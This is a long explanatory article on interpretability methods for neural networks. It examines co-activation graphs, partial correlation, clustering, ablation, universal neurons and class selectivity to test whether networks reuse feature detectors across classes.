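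$$\phi = \frac{1}{3}\sqrt{\frac{10-k}{k}}.$$

| Classes the neuron is on for | Correlation with each of them | Edge at a threshold of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | kept |
| 2 | 0.667 | kept |
| 5 | 0.333 | kept |
| 6 | 0.272 | removed |

The neuron is a perfect detector in every row. Its correlation with each class falls only because it is also on for the other classes. A threshold of 0.3 therefore removes the edges between the most widely shared detectors and their classes, and these detectors matter most to the hypothesis about reuse. Spearman correlation wouldn't change this, because it equals $\phi$ when each neuron can only be on or off.

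Horta and colleagues acknowledge that the threshold biases their results, and this example suggests one way it does so. In the CIFAR-10 graph, an ideal eye detector that was on for all six animal classes would lose its edges to their outputs, while a neuron that was on for all four vehicle classes would keep its edges, with a correlation of 0.408. Real outputs are graded, so the exact cut-off would differ. The eye detector could still have edges to other hidden neurons, but the graph would no longer show which classes it responded to.

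With more classes, the effect is more severe. For $K$ equal classes the formula becomes

$$\phi = \sqrt{\frac{K-k}{k(K-1)}}.$$

A detector keeps its class edges if it is on for at most ten classes, whether there are 100 classes or 1,000. With 1,000 classes, that limit is only 1% of them. A fur detector that was on for 100 of the 1,000 classes would have a correlation of only 0.095 with each of those 100.

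The most direct check is to record how often the neuron is on in each class, without a threshold. Another remedy is to divide $\phi$ by its highest possible value given how often each of the two neurons is on. The corrected value is then 1 in every row of the table.

But this correction inflates correlations for neurons that are almost always on. Suppose a neuron is on for all but one of 100 pictures, and the exception is random. The exception has a 90% chance of falling outside a given class of ten pictures, in which case the neuron's corrected correlation with that class is 1. The correction would restore the fur detector's edges, but it would also add many edges that mean very little.

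### Two identical neurons

In the last example, neurons f and g are both on whenever a picture shows fur and off otherwise. Their correlation is 1. The network has a "cat" output and a "dog" output, which also take input from other neurons that distinguish cats from dogs. Fur could reach the outputs in at least three ways:

| Wiring | Switch off f | Switch off g | Switch off both |
|---|---|---|---|
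| Both outputs take input from f only | cats and dogs affected | no change | cats and dogs affected |
| "Cat" takes input from f, "dog" from g | cats affected | dogs affected | cats and dogs affected |
| Both outputs take the higher of f and g | no change | no change | cats and dogs affected |

With the first wiring, g is a perfect fur detector that the network never uses. With the second, the network has a separate fur detector for each animal and reuses neither. With the third, it uses the same two neurons for both animals, and either neuron can substitute for the other.

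Since f and g are always equal, every activation in the network, including the outputs, is the same in all three wirings. The co-activation graph is therefore the same too, although two of the networks reuse a fur detector and the third doesn't. So co-activation alone can't establish reuse, no matter how many pictures of this kind a researcher adds.

Ablation settles the question only if the researcher tests it on both classes and also removes the neurons together. Removing only g would change nothing in either the first or the third wiring, and the researcher might conclude in both cases that g has no function.

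A co-activation graph can still help in choosing which neurons to remove together. A large network has far too many combinations of neurons to test them all, and a correlation of 1 is a good reason to test f and g as a pair.

### Why correlation leaves the cause open

*Towards Causal Representation Learning* (2021) presents the general problem through Reichenbach's common cause principle. If two quantities are statistically dependent, some variable influences both and explains the dependence. That variable can be one of the two quantities, in which case it influences the other.

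The number of storks in a European country predicts its birth rate fairly well. Storks might bring babies, babies might attract storks, or economic development might affect both. Without further assumptions, we can't determine which is right from data on storks and births, because all three can produce the same data.

Mehler and Kording count one neuron as influencing another if perturbing the first would change the activity of the second. They argue that a single third neuron could produce any pattern of joint activity between two neurons, so infinitely many causal models fit any one correlation. They worry most that researchers record a few hundred neurons while millions of unrecorded neurons affect the recorded ones.

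Correlation can mislead even when researchers record every neuron in an artificial network, because the picture is a common cause of all the activations. This happened in the fur and grass example, where we could see every neuron.

Reid, Headley and colleagues (2019) are more optimistic in *Advancing functional connectivity research from association to causation*. They agree that a correlation doesn't show the direction of influence or whether the influence is direct, but they value it because it makes some causal models more likely than others. Suppose two brain regions each correlate with a third, but not with each other. Both probably influence the third, since a common cause or a chain of influence would normally make the first two correlate as well.

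In some conditions, correlations can be used to reconstruct direct connections between neurons. Wakhloo and Mizera (2026), in *Connectivity from activity in spiking neural networks*, simulated networks whose neurons send brief pulses to one another. They recorded 200 of 1,000 neurons for 5.6 hours and reconstructed the direct connections between those 200. Their method depends on timing, because a direct connection creates a fast peak in the correlation between two neurons' pulses, while a path through a third neuron creates a slower one.

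It also depends on inputs that fluctuate independently from neuron to neuron. If a random fluctuation begins in one neuron and a trace of it appears in another, the signal must have travelled from the first to the second. *Towards Causal Representation Learning* calls such independent noises "information probes".

An image classifier in normal use has neither advantage. Its neurons have no random fluctuations of their own, because the picture determines every activation. A co-activation graph is built from one number per neuron for each picture, so it contains no information about timing. Even a perfect reconstruction of the connections would add little for researchers who want to know what the neurons do, since they can already look up every weight.

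### Indirect links and partial correlation

Correlation can also link two neurons that have no direct connection because both have a connection to a third. Masuda and colleagues illustrate this with two groups of three nodes. In each group, nodes i and j interact with k but not directly with each other:

| Group | i and k (direct) | j and k (direct) | i and j (indirect) | i and j, controlling for k |
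|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.4 | −0.035 |
| Second | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.092 |

No single threshold keeps all four direct links while removing both indirect ones. A threshold of 0.5 removes the indirect link in the first group, but also both direct links in the second. Lowering it to 0.3 keeps all four direct links, but also the indirect link in the first group.

Masuda and colleagues also report that thresholding tends to create too many triangles (three nodes all linked to one another), even when the data are random and independent. A tightly linked group in a thresholded graph could therefore be partly a product of thresholding.

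The last column of the table shows the partial correlation, which measures how strongly i and j are associated after removing the part of each that k predicts:

$$r_{ij\cdot k} = \frac{r_{ij}-r_{ik}r_{jk}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{ik}^2)(1-r_{jk}^2)}}.$$

Partial correlation brings both indirect links close to zero. It also correctly gives zero for the two neurons in the cats and cars example. They correlate with each other at 0.5, and each correlates with the class at 0.707, so controlling for the class gives a numerator of 0.5 − 0.707² = 0.

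But partial correlation can create links as well as remove them. Suppose neurons a and b are independent, each is on for half the pictures, and a later neuron c outputs a + b. The correlation between a and b is 0, and each correlates with c at 0.707. Controlling for c makes the partial correlation between a and b (0 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = −1, the strongest possible negative link. For example, if c is 1 and a is on, b must be off.

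*A Theoretical Investigation of the Relationship between Structural Equation Modeling and Partial Correlation in Functional MRI Effective Connectivity* gives the general condition for the linear models it considers. The structure guarantees a partial correlation of zero between two regions only if neither affects the other and they don't jointly influence a third. Neural networks often violate this condition, since in a fully connected network any two neurons in one hidden layer send their outputs to the same neurons in the next.

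Reid and colleagues suggest dropping any link that appears in the partial correlations but not in the ordinary ones. This would correctly remove the link between a and b. They note that this rule fails when two nodes have both a common cause and a common effect, as two neurons in the same layer of a classifier usually do.

Controlling only for earlier layers avoids the problem of common effects, but it can remove too much. Before the ReLU, a neuron's value is a weighted sum of the previous layer's activations plus a constant, so controlling for that whole layer leaves no variation to correlate. Identical neurons cause a similar failure. In the earlier example, controlling for g leaves no variation in f, and the formula gives 0/0.

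Partial correlation also requires more observations than nodes and gives less stable results than ordinary correlation, according to *Discordant attributes of structural and functional brain connectivity in a two-layer multiplex network*. A common remedy is regularisation, which adds a penalty that discourages large or numerous links. *Regularized partial correlation provides reliable functional connectivity estimates while correcting for widespread confounding* recommends this approach for brain data but describes even partial correlation as an imperfect measure of causality.

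### Changing the inputs or the network

Balancing the inputs works well for fur and grass, but it can mean discarding many photographs. The first sample had only 10 photographs with fur alone and 10 with grass alone, so a sample with equal numbers of each combination could use only 40 of the 100 photographs. With ten features there are 1,024 combinations, and some may never occur in real photographs. The researcher also has to think of a feature before balancing it.

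Editing pictures can supply the missing combinations, such as a dog on sand instead of grass. But *Towards Causal Representation Learning* notes that vision systems can fail badly when a familiar object appears in a context where it rarely appeared in training. If a supposed fur detector stops responding to the edited picture, the unusual combination may be the cause. Replacing the grass with different grass would help check whether the editing itself changes the neuron's response.

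Community algorithms that allow overlap could put the neuron that responds to tigers and zebras in a group for each animal instead of forcing it into one. This would better describe when the neuron is active, but it would not distinguish a stripe detector from a neuron that responds to a mixture of orange fur and upright manes.

Ablation can distinguish the three wirings for fur, but it turns f off while g is on, a combination that no picture would produce. Some of the damage could come from that unfamiliar state rather than from the loss of information about fur. Setting f to its average of 0.5 may be less disruptive, though that value is also unnatural because f is otherwise always 0 or 1.

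To show that the network reuses a stripe detector for tigers and zebras, a researcher would need to test what the neuron responds to, using pictures that separate stripes from other features. They would also need to switch the neuron off for pictures of tigers and of zebras to test whether the network depends on it for both.

Even then, the network might detect a tiger's stripes and a zebra's separately and send both results to the same neuron. This case led Csordás and colleagues to define modules by weights. To check for separate detection, the researcher would have to switch off the neuron's incoming connections separately.

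## Groups of neurons compared with random groups

Switching off enough neurons will damage almost any network, so damage alone doesn't show that those neurons form a group with its own function. In 2021, Hod and colleagues clustered the neurons of several image classifiers and compared each cluster with random groups of the same size from the same layer. Horta's removal experiments didn't include this comparison.

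The smaller networks classified handwritten digits. Some were fully connected, with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, and others were convolutional, with three layers of 64 filters. A VGG network with 13 convolutional layers classified CIFAR-10 photographs. Hod and colleagues trained five copies of each of these and also tested the pretrained ImageNet classifiers VGG-16, VGG-19 and ResNet18.

### Finding the clusters

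Hod and colleagues made two graphs of each network, one from its weights and one from squared Spearman correlations between activations. They divided both with spectral clustering, which looks for a division with a low normalised cut:

$$\text{n-cut} = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{W(X_i,\bar{X}_i)}{\mathrm{vol}(X_i)}.$$

The sum runs over the $k$ clusters. $W(X_i,\bar{X}_i)$ is the total weight of the edges that leave cluster $X_i$, and $\mathrm{vol}(X_i)$ adds up the total edge weight of each node in the cluster. A cluster adds 0 to the sum if no edge leaves it and 1 if every edge does. In the modularity example, where four neurons have edges ab = 0.8, cd = 0.8 and bc = 0.4, the clusters {a, b} and {c, d} give 0.4/2 + 0.4/2 = 0.4. The clusters {a, c} and {b, d} give 2, the highest possible value for two clusters.

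Finding the lowest value exactly would take too long in a large graph, so the algorithm approximates it. It calculates $k$ coordinates for each neuron from the eigenvectors of a matrix derived from the graph. Strongly linked neurons tend to get similar coordinates, and the algorithm groups neurons with similar coordinates.

Unlike with the Louvain algorithm, the researcher has to choose the number of clusters. Hod and colleagues used 16 for the smaller networks and 32 for the ImageNet classifiers, and got broadly similar results with 8 or 12 on CIFAR-10. They then split each cluster by layer, since different layers represent different things. They also repeated the process with clusters found one layer at a time.

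### Importance and coherence

Hod and colleagues measured a group's importance by setting all weights into and out of it to zero and recording the drop in accuracy on test images.

They also measured coherence, the degree to which a group's neurons respond to related features. For each group, they adjusted an image's pixels step by step to maximise the group's total activation. If one image strongly excites the whole group, its neurons probably have something in common. In another test, they removed the group and compared the drops in accuracy for the most and least affected classes. A large difference suggests that the group serves particular classes.

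They ranked each cluster against 19 random groups and combined the ranks into a Fisher statistic, the average of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the cluster's position on a scale from 0 (best) to 1 (worst). Clusters no better than random groups would give 0.98. A cluster that ranks above all 19 random groups has $p$ = 0.025 and contributes 3.69, while one that ranks below them all contributes only 0.03. If half the clusters in a network ranked first and half ranked last, the statistic would be 1.86, well above chance, even though the average rank would be in the middle.

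Hod and colleagues therefore also report an effect measure, the average of $2x/(x+\mu)$, where $x$ is the cluster's result and $\mu$ is the mean result of its random groups. It is 1 when the two are equal and 1.2 when the cluster's result is 50% higher. The table gives the Fisher statistic followed by the effect measure, for clusters found across the whole network:

| Network | Graph | Importance | One exciting image | Uneven damage to classes |
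|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, digits | weights | 2.13 / 1.12 | 1.32 / 1.00 | 0.91 / 0.70 |
| | correlations | 1.46 / 0.88 | 1.34 / 1.02 | 1.00 / 0.65 |
| Convolutional, digits | weights | 1.29 / 0.84 | 1.10 / 1.00 | 0.84 / 0.53 |
| | correlations | 1.73 / 1.08 | 1.09 / 0.93 | 0.70 / 0.54 |
| VGG, CIFAR-10 | weights | 1.50 / 0.68 | 1.46 / 0.87 | 2.12 / 0.41 |
| | correlations | 1.40 / 0.93 | 2.34 / 1.33 | 0.97 / 0.68 |
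| VGG-16, ImageNet | weights | 2.54 / 1.21 | 1.72 / 1.04 | 0.49 / 0.79 |
| | correlations | 1.89 / 1.13 | 1.82 / 1.07 | 0.63 / 0.86 |
| ResNet18, ImageNet | weights | 1.42 / 0.93 | not reported | 1.13 / 0.96 |
| | correlations | 1.30 / 0.98 | not reported | 0.92 / 0.98 |

Every network had more clusters of unusual importance than chance would produce, but the typical cluster was often no more important than a random group. On average, removing a cluster did more damage than removing a random group in VGG-16, but less in ResNet18 and the CIFAR-10 network.

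In the test of whether one artificial image can excite a whole group of neurons, the strongest result came from the CIFAR-10 network's correlation-based clusters. The test favours such clusters, though, because neurons that vary together on real photographs can be expected to respond together to one artificial image. Weight-based clusters are better evidence because they were formed without using activations. In VGG-16 and VGG-19, their scores were roughly 10% to 20% higher than those of random groups, but in the CIFAR-10 network they had no clear advantage.

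Clusters mostly failed the class test. The effect measure was below 1 in every row, so removing a cluster usually harmed the classes more evenly than removing a random group. In VGG-16, removing a cluster did more damage overall but still spread it more evenly. We would expect this if clusters detected general features that many classes share, so it is weak evidence for reuse. But removing a cluster could also harm all classes evenly by disrupting later layers in some general way.

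Duplicate neurons could also explain the importance result. In the earlier example with two identical fur detectors, a random group would usually contain only one of them, and the other could take its place. A cluster would probably contain both. To check this, Hod and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks without a penalty on large weights and without dropout, which switches off random neurons at each training step and so encourages duplicates. The effect measure for importance rose from 0.68–0.96 to 0.99–1.05, which suggests that duplicates were not the main cause. However, the paper prints the same figures for these networks' exciting-image scores. One set is presumably a copying mistake, so both are in doubt.

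Random groups of the same size and layer also don't control for how much each neuron matters individually. A clustering algorithm might gather neurons that are each important for unrelated reasons, and removing that cluster would do more damage than removing most random groups. A stricter comparison would also match the random groups to the cluster on how much damage removing each neuron alone does. If removing the whole cluster still did more damage than removing the matched groups, its neurons would probably matter as a group.

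### Clusters compared with shuffled weights

*Clusterability in Neural Networks*, written by many of the same researchers, measures how cleanly the weights themselves divide into groups. The researchers calculated the normalised cut for 12 clusters. If we pick a cluster at random and then pick one of its edges with probability proportional to its weight, the normalised cut divided by 12 is the probability that the edge leads out of the cluster.

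For comparison, they shuffled the weights within each layer 50 times and clustered each shuffled network. Shuffling keeps the same set of weights but destroys their arrangement. They also varied how they trained the networks, using dropout, two kinds of penalty on large weights (L1 and L2) and pruning, which set 90% of the weights to zero during further training. The fully connected digit networks gave these averages:

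| Training | N-cut, trained | N-cut, shuffled | Networks that beat all 50 shuffles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 10.02 | 10.17 | 5 of 5 |
| Dropout | 9.97 | 10.30 | 5 of 5 |
| L1 penalty | 9.06 | 6.50 | 0 of 5 |
| L2 penalty | 9.64 | 9.39 | 1 of 5 |
| Standard, pruned | 8.88 | 9.18 | 5 of 5 |
| Dropout, pruned | 8.35 | 9.25 | 5 of 5 |
| L1 penalty, pruned | 10.06 | 2.72 | 0 of 5 |
| L2 penalty, pruned | 8.34 | 8.60 | 3 of 5 |

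A lower cut means a cleaner division. Before pruning, the L1 networks had a lower cut than the standard or dropout networks, but shuffling their weights lowered it much further. The arrangement of weights that these networks learned was therefore harder to divide than a random arrangement of the same weights.

Dropout and pruning together gave the largest advantage over shuffled weights. Even with both, about 70% of a cluster's edge weight led outside it, compared with 77% after shuffling. In the standard networks, the figures were 84% and 85%. Chance doesn't explain the clusters, but they are far from separate modules.

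Pruning alone could have created the clusters by removing the right connections. The researchers tested this by shuffling only the non-zero weights, which preserves the pattern of connections. The trained networks still divided more cleanly than the shuffled ones, so the sizes of the remaining weights also matter.

The result didn't hold for every network. After pruning, none of the small convolutional networks divided more cleanly than all their shuffles. On CIFAR-10, the VGG networks did so reliably only when the researchers combined dropout with pruning. All six ImageNet classifiers divided more cleanly than at least 99 of 100 shuffles, but some margins were small, such as 4.13 against 4.19 for ResNet-50. The result also depended on the number of clusters, since none of the pruned fully connected networks divided more cleanly than all their shuffles when the researchers looked for only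 two clusters.

They also trained networks on images made of random pixels with random labels. With 60,000 images, the networks learned nothing and divided into clusters no more cleanly than their shuffled versions. With 3,000 images and longer training, all ten networks trained without dropout memorised the labels, and all ten divided more cleanly than any of their shuffled versions. Learning, rather than weight adjustment alone, therefore seems to produce the clusters. But random pixels contain no fur, wheels or other general features, so a network can form cleaner clusters than chance would produce without having any reusable feature detectors.

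Tasks with separable parts gave more encouraging results. The researchers put two digits side by side and trained networks to output the last digit of their sum. Relative to shuffled versions of themselves, these networks divided into clusters more cleanly than networks that saw the same digit twice and only had to name it. Hod and colleagues later found that almost every first-layer cluster in networks trained on the sum responded mainly to one half of the image, while random groups of neurons were less selective. This is good evidence of specialisation because the researchers knew in advance which parts of the task could be done separately.

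A similar prediction failed when the researchers trained a network on digit images mixed with images of vertical lines. They expected the network to handle the two kinds of image in separate groups of neurons and to divide more cleanly than a network trained on either kind alone, but its normalised cut fell between the values for the two separate datasets.

### Roles of communities and changes during training

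Watanabe, Hiramatsu and Kashino (2018), in *Understanding Community Structure in Layered Neural Networks*, had already tried to describe what each community does. They put neurons from the same layer in one community if those neurons had similar connections to the layers before and after, so two neurons can belong to the same community without being connected to each other.

To find which inputs affected a community, they replaced one input at a time with its average and measured how much the community's activations changed. They then replaced the community's activations with their averages and measured the change in each of the network's outputs. These measurements give each community a profile of the inputs it depends on and the outputs it affects. The profiles give more information about function than the clusters alone, but any random group of neurons would have one too. Showing that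 the communities are special would require their profiles to be more distinct than those of random groups.

Mostafa and Mondal (2021), in *On the Evolution of Neuron Communities in a Deep Learning Architecture*, followed communities of neurons during the training of fully connected networks that classified digits, fashion items, CIFAR-10 photographs and pictures of crop plants. For each class, they selected the neurons with the highest average activation. They linked two neurons according to the share of that class's images on which both were above their own average activations, then added up the links over all classes.

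They repeated this for every hidden layer at every training iteration. The modularity of the graph was closely related to training accuracy, and the sets of neurons representing different classes became more distinct as training went on. Raj and Mileo's networks, described earlier, show that this relationship isn't universal.

Mostafa and Mondal's method also makes class-based communities more likely from the start, because it selects neurons by their response to each class. It counts co-activations without correcting for chance, so it has the problem with busy neurons described earlier.

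### The same detectors in separately trained networks

If a feature detector is useful in general, we might expect training to produce it again from different random starting weights. In *Convergent Learning*, Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) trained four networks of the same design on ImageNet, which reached accuracies between 58.6% and 58.9%. They then correlated the activations of neurons in one network with those in the same layer of another, over the same images. For convolutional layers, they compared the filters' activations at each position instead of averaging over the image.

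One method matched each neuron in the first network to the most strongly correlated neuron in the second, so several could share a match. The other method gave every neuron a different match, using an algorithm to find the pairing with the highest total correlation.

For most first-layer filters, both methods chose the same partner. The correlations ranged from nearly 1 for the best-matched filters to about 0.3 for the worst, so some filters had close counterparts while others seemed to be specific to one network. On average, matches were best in the first layer and worst in the fourth. Li and colleagues found similar results using mutual information, which also captures nonlinear relationships.

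A network may have a feature even when the match is poor. Li and colleagues suggest that one network might use six filters to represent faces while another uses five, which would leave one filter without a partner. They also found that groups of neurons in different networks could carry much the same information even when the individual neurons differed.

A good match can mislead too, because the best of thousands of candidates will correlate somewhat by chance. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) tested for this in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, using five language models trained from different random starts. For each neuron in one model, they found the highest correlation with any neuron in each of the other four, measured over 100 million tokens of text. They then repeated the search after replacing the neurons in each layer with random mixtures of those neurons. The mixtures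 carry nearly the same information, but none of them corresponds to a single neuron.

For each neuron, they subtracted its best correlation with a mixture from its best correlation with a single neuron, then averaged this excess over the four models. For example, a neuron whose best correlations averaged 0.8 with single neurons and 0.25 with mixtures would have an excess of 0.55. They called a neuron universal if its excess was above 0.5, though they acknowledged that this cut-off is arbitrary.

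By this standard, 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons in GPT2-medium were universal, or about 1.3%. The share was 1.26% in Pythia-160M, another small language model, and 4.16% in GPT2-small. These shares are low even though the matched models had the same design and training data, which should make universal neurons easier to find. Gurnee and colleagues conclude that individual neurons are the wrong unit for explaining most of what a network does.

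The universal neurons were often easy to interpret. They were usually inactive but occasionally very active, as we would expect of a feature detector. The most common type responded to one word or part of a word. Others responded to plurals, to medical text or to a comma just before the current word. For 18 of the 26 letters, a universal neuron responded most strongly to the letter itself and less strongly to words beginning with it.

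If a detector recurs across models, it isn't just an accident of one set of starting weights. But the models all learned from the same text, so they may share the detector because it is useful for that text. For example, a medical detector is useful for a collection full of medical abstracts, but might not be for a different collection. Training models on different data would test this.

The test data can also make different detectors appear to match. In the earlier sample of photographs, a fur detector in one network and a grass detector in another would correlate at 0.6. Even a true match is not evidence of reuse within a network, because a neuron that responds to one word can recur in all five models without serving any wider purpose.

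Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, studied when such neurons appear. They compared five GPT2-small models at three points in training, using 5 million tokens. The share of neurons that were universal rose from 4.74% after 100,000 training steps to 5.71% after 300,000. These figures aren't directly comparable with the earlier 4.16%, because Nandan and colleagues counted matches separately for each pair of models instead of averaging over four. More than 80% of universal neurons were still universal at the next point, and more than 90% in the last two layers.

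They also tested whether the models depend on these neurons. Switching off all the universal neurons changed the models' predictions substantially, while switching off all the others reportedly changed little. If the second experiment really switched off all the others, it removed about 94% of the neurons, and it is hard to believe that this did almost no harm. The paper doesn't give the size of the comparison group. Hod and colleagues' design would settle the question by comparing the universal neurons with random groups of non-universal neurons, matched in number and layer.

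## Removing the neurons that respond to one class or object

Hod and colleagues removed whole clusters without first finding out what the neurons in them responded to. Other researchers have worked one neuron at a time, naming the object it seems to detect and then switching it off to see which classes the network recognises less accurately.

### Naming a neuron

In *Network Dissection* (2017), Bau, Zhou and colleagues introduced an automatic way to name the neurons of an image network. They combined several collections of labelled pictures into one that covers 1,197 concepts, including objects, object parts, materials, textures and colours. Most labels apply to individual pixels, and one pixel can have several. For example, a pixel on a cat's leg might be labelled "cat", "leg" and "black".

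The method has four steps:

1. Run every picture through the network and record the neuron's activation in each region, which gives a coarse map of where the neuron is active.
2. Find the activation that the neuron exceeds in only 0.5% of all positions in all pictures.
3. Enlarge each map to the size of its picture and mark every pixel above that threshold.
4. Compare the marked pixels with the labelled pixels for each concept, and name the neuron after the concept that matches best.

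The score for a match is the intersection over union:

$$\mathrm{IoU} = \frac{\text{pixels both marked and labelled}}{\text{pixels marked, labelled or both}}.$$

If a neuron marks 200 pixels, 300 pixels show an airplane, and 100 are in both sets, the score is 100/400 = 0.25. Bau and colleagues call a neuron a detector if its best score is above 0.04.

A score of 0.04 is a low bar, since two sets of the same size can reach it when only about 8% of each lies in the other. The bar is low partly because the threshold is fixed. A neuron that marks 0.5% of pixels can't score above 0.05 for a concept that covers 10% of them, even if every marked pixel is correct. The method keeps only the best label, so it would count a neuron that responds to both cats and cars as a detector for just one of them.

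In *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) had raters look at the images that most strongly activated each of the 256 neurons in the last convolutional layer of a version of AlexNet, an early image classifier, trained to recognise scenes. The raters found a describable pattern for 194 neurons. For these, they accepted 71% of the automatic labels and 91% of the labels that other people had written. Of the 194 neurons, 114 responded to objects. In the first layer, colours were the most common type, accounting for 36 of the 57 interpretable neurons.

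In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) applied the method to a VGG-16 network that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene. This time they marked the top 1% of positions and used a second network to label the pictures. The 512 neurons in the last convolutional layer matched 93 distinct concepts (51 objects, 22 parts, 12 materials and 8 colours), and several neurons could match the same concept.

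One neuron matched airplanes, although the training labels named only scenes such as "airfield" and "hangar". Its overlap score was only 0.09, but in a separate test on ImageNet photographs, a threshold on its highest activation distinguished airliners and warplanes from other objects with a balanced accuracy of 85.6%, where guessing would give 50%. This result is better evidence for a feature detector than the overlap score, though the neuron may also respond to things that often surround airplanes, such as runways.

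### Mixing the neurons of a layer

In 2017, Bau and colleagues tested whether any direction in a layer would match concepts as well as the individual neurons do. They rotated AlexNet's last convolutional layer, replacing its 256 neurons with 256 random mixtures of them. A rotation loses no information. For example, it could turn two neurons f and g into (f + g)/√2 and (f − g)/√2, from which a later layer can recover f and g exactly.

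The rotated layer matched 80% fewer distinct concepts. Zhou and colleagues then retrained the later layers of a similar network, and accuracy was 51.9% with the original version and 51.7% with a rotated one. The later layers could use the mixtures almost as well as the original neurons, but concepts lined up with individual neurons far more often than with random directions. This supports specialisation, but it also means that a network doesn't need such neurons to be accurate. Batch normalisation, a technique that rescales each neuron's activations during training, also reduced the number of matched concepts, while accuracy was 50.5% with it and about 50.0% without it.

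Researchers can also name and remove units other than single neurons. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) defines a unit as any single number that depends on the network's input. This includes the activation along a direction that mixes several neurons, or of a feature from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to represent a layer's activations using a few items from a large dictionary.

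Zhou and colleagues also took an AlexNet trained on ImageNet objects and continued training it on scenes. Of the 256 neurons in the last convolutional layer, 139 kept the same label. When the training went from scenes to objects, 135 did. Some of the others changed to something similar, such as two dog detectors that became detectors for horses and cows. A detector that keeps its label is a good candidate for reuse, but the new training may just have had little effect on it. Removing it and testing the network on both tasks would help distinguish these explanations.

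### Selective neurons and overall accuracy

A neuron's name describes when it is active, not whether the network uses it. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, asked whether neurons that prefer one class are especially important. They measured the preference with a class selectivity index:

$$SI = \frac{\mu_{\max}-\mu_{\text{rest}}}{\mu_{\max}+\mu_{\text{rest}}}.$$

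Here $\mu_{\max}$ is the neuron's average activation on the class that excites it most, and $\mu_{\text{rest}}$ is its average over all the other classes. For example:

- A neuron that averages 0.9 on cats and 0.1 on the other classes has an index of (0.9 − 0.1)/(0.9 + 0.1) = 0.8.
- A neuron that averages 0.5 on every class has an index of (0.5 − 0.5)/(0.5 + 0.5) = 0.

Morcos and colleagues switched off one neuron at a time and recorded how much the network's error on test images increased. In a network for handwritten digits, the Spearman correlation between a neuron's selectivity and the increase in error was 0.095. In a CIFAR-10 network it was −0.428, so removing more selective neurons tended to increase error less. Early layers produced most of this negative correlation, and later layers showed no relationship. In a 50-layer ImageNet network, removing selective neurons increased error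 no more than removing others.

They also found that networks depend more on individual neurons when they memorise. They shuffled the labels of some training images, so that a network could learn those labels only by memorising them. As they removed neurons in random order, accuracy on the training images fell faster in these networks than in networks trained on the true labels. They then compared 200 networks trained on the same unaltered CIFAR-10 images. The five that did best on new images lost less accuracy when neurons were removed than the five that did worst. A neuron can therefore be important without detecting any general feature, since it may help the network remember particular images.

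Morcos and colleagues concluded that studying highly selective neurons may be misleading. They added that they had measured selectivity for classes, and that the result might not hold for selectivity for features.

### Losses in particular classes

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, replied that overall accuracy hides large losses in a few classes. One neuron in an AlexNet trained on 365 kinds of scene responded to beds. Removing it lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points on youth hostels and by 15 on bedrooms. Averaged over all 365 classes, those two losses account for about 0.1 points, half of the overall drop. Horta's PageRank experiments measured only overall accuracy, so they could have missed losses of this kind.

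Effects like the bed neuron's were common in its layer. For more than half of the neurons there, removal lowered accuracy by over 10 points on at least one class, while overall accuracy never fell by as much as 1 point. Removing a waterfall neuron lowered accuracy on the "waterfall" class by 50 points and also reduced it on fountains and hot springs.

The largest of 365 losses will be fairly high by chance, so these figures need a baseline. Zhou and colleagues compared them with the effect of removing random mixtures of neurons, which generally did less damage to the worst-affected class. They also found that removing a more selective neuron did more damage to its worst-affected class but less damage overall. A simple classifier given only a neuron's selectivity for each class correctly predicted the worst-affected class 38% of the time in networks it had not been trained on. Class selectivity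 is therefore a fairly good guide to which class a neuron matters most for, but a poor guide to its overall importance.

In 2020, Bau and colleagues extended this to small groups of neurons. For each class, they ranked the 512 neurons in VGG-16's last convolutional layer by how much removing each one alone reduced accuracy on that class in the training images. They then removed the top neurons together and tested the network on new images. The four most important neurons for "ski resort" detected snow, mountains, houses and trees.

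| Neurons removed | Ski resort or not (guessing: 50%) | All 365 classes (guessing: 0.27%) |
|---|---|---|
| none | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| top 4 for ski resorts | 64.0% | not reported |
| top 20 for ski resorts | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| all except those 20 | 77.7% | 2.1% |

The other classes behaved similarly. Removing the top 20 neurons for a class left its accuracy at 53.0% on average, close to guessing. The drop depends on which neurons are removed. Zhou and colleagues found in AlexNet that removing the ten neurons most important to a class lowered its accuracy by more than 40 points, while removing randomly chosen neurons made almost no difference.

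The classes must share neurons. If each of the 365 classes has its own top 20, there are 7,300 places for 512 neurons, so the average neuron is among the top 20 for about 14 classes. But a shared neuron may mix unrelated features, as in the example with tigers and zebras.

Bau and colleagues found that neurons among the four most important for many classes matched concepts more closely than neurons important to one class or none. This favours shared features, because a neuron that mixed unrelated features would be expected to match any single concept less well. Some mixing is still possible, since the bar for a match was low and each neuron got only one label. Bau and colleagues also didn't test whether a neuron mattered to each class because of the same feature.

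They observed the effect on an object more directly in a network that generates pictures of churches. Switching off the 20 neurons that best matched trees removed 53.3% of the tree pixels over 10,000 pictures and left buildings unchanged. The network drew the walls that the trees had hidden. Switching on 20 door neurons added doors to buildings, in styles that suited the buildings, but almost never added a door to a tree or the sky. The same neurons therefore had a similar effect in many pictures, which is good evidence of reuse within this network. Since almost half the tree pixels remained, other neurons must also have helped to draw trees.

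### Training with more or less selectivity

Removing a neuron shows whether a finished network depends on it. It can't show whether the network had to learn such a neuron in the first place, as Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, point out. They therefore changed the training. A network normally learns by reducing a loss, a number that measures its mistakes, and they added a term for the average selectivity index of its neurons:

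$$\text{loss} = \text{classification loss} - \alpha\,\overline{SI}.$$

A positive $\alpha$ makes training favour selective neurons, and a negative $\alpha$ makes it favour unselective ones. Leavitt and Morcos trained 20 copies of each network at each setting. Reducing selectivity did little harm, and in one network it helped:

| Network | Usual average index | Reduced to | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
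| ResNet18, Tiny ImageNet | 0.35 | 0.22 | rose from 51.57% to 53.60% |
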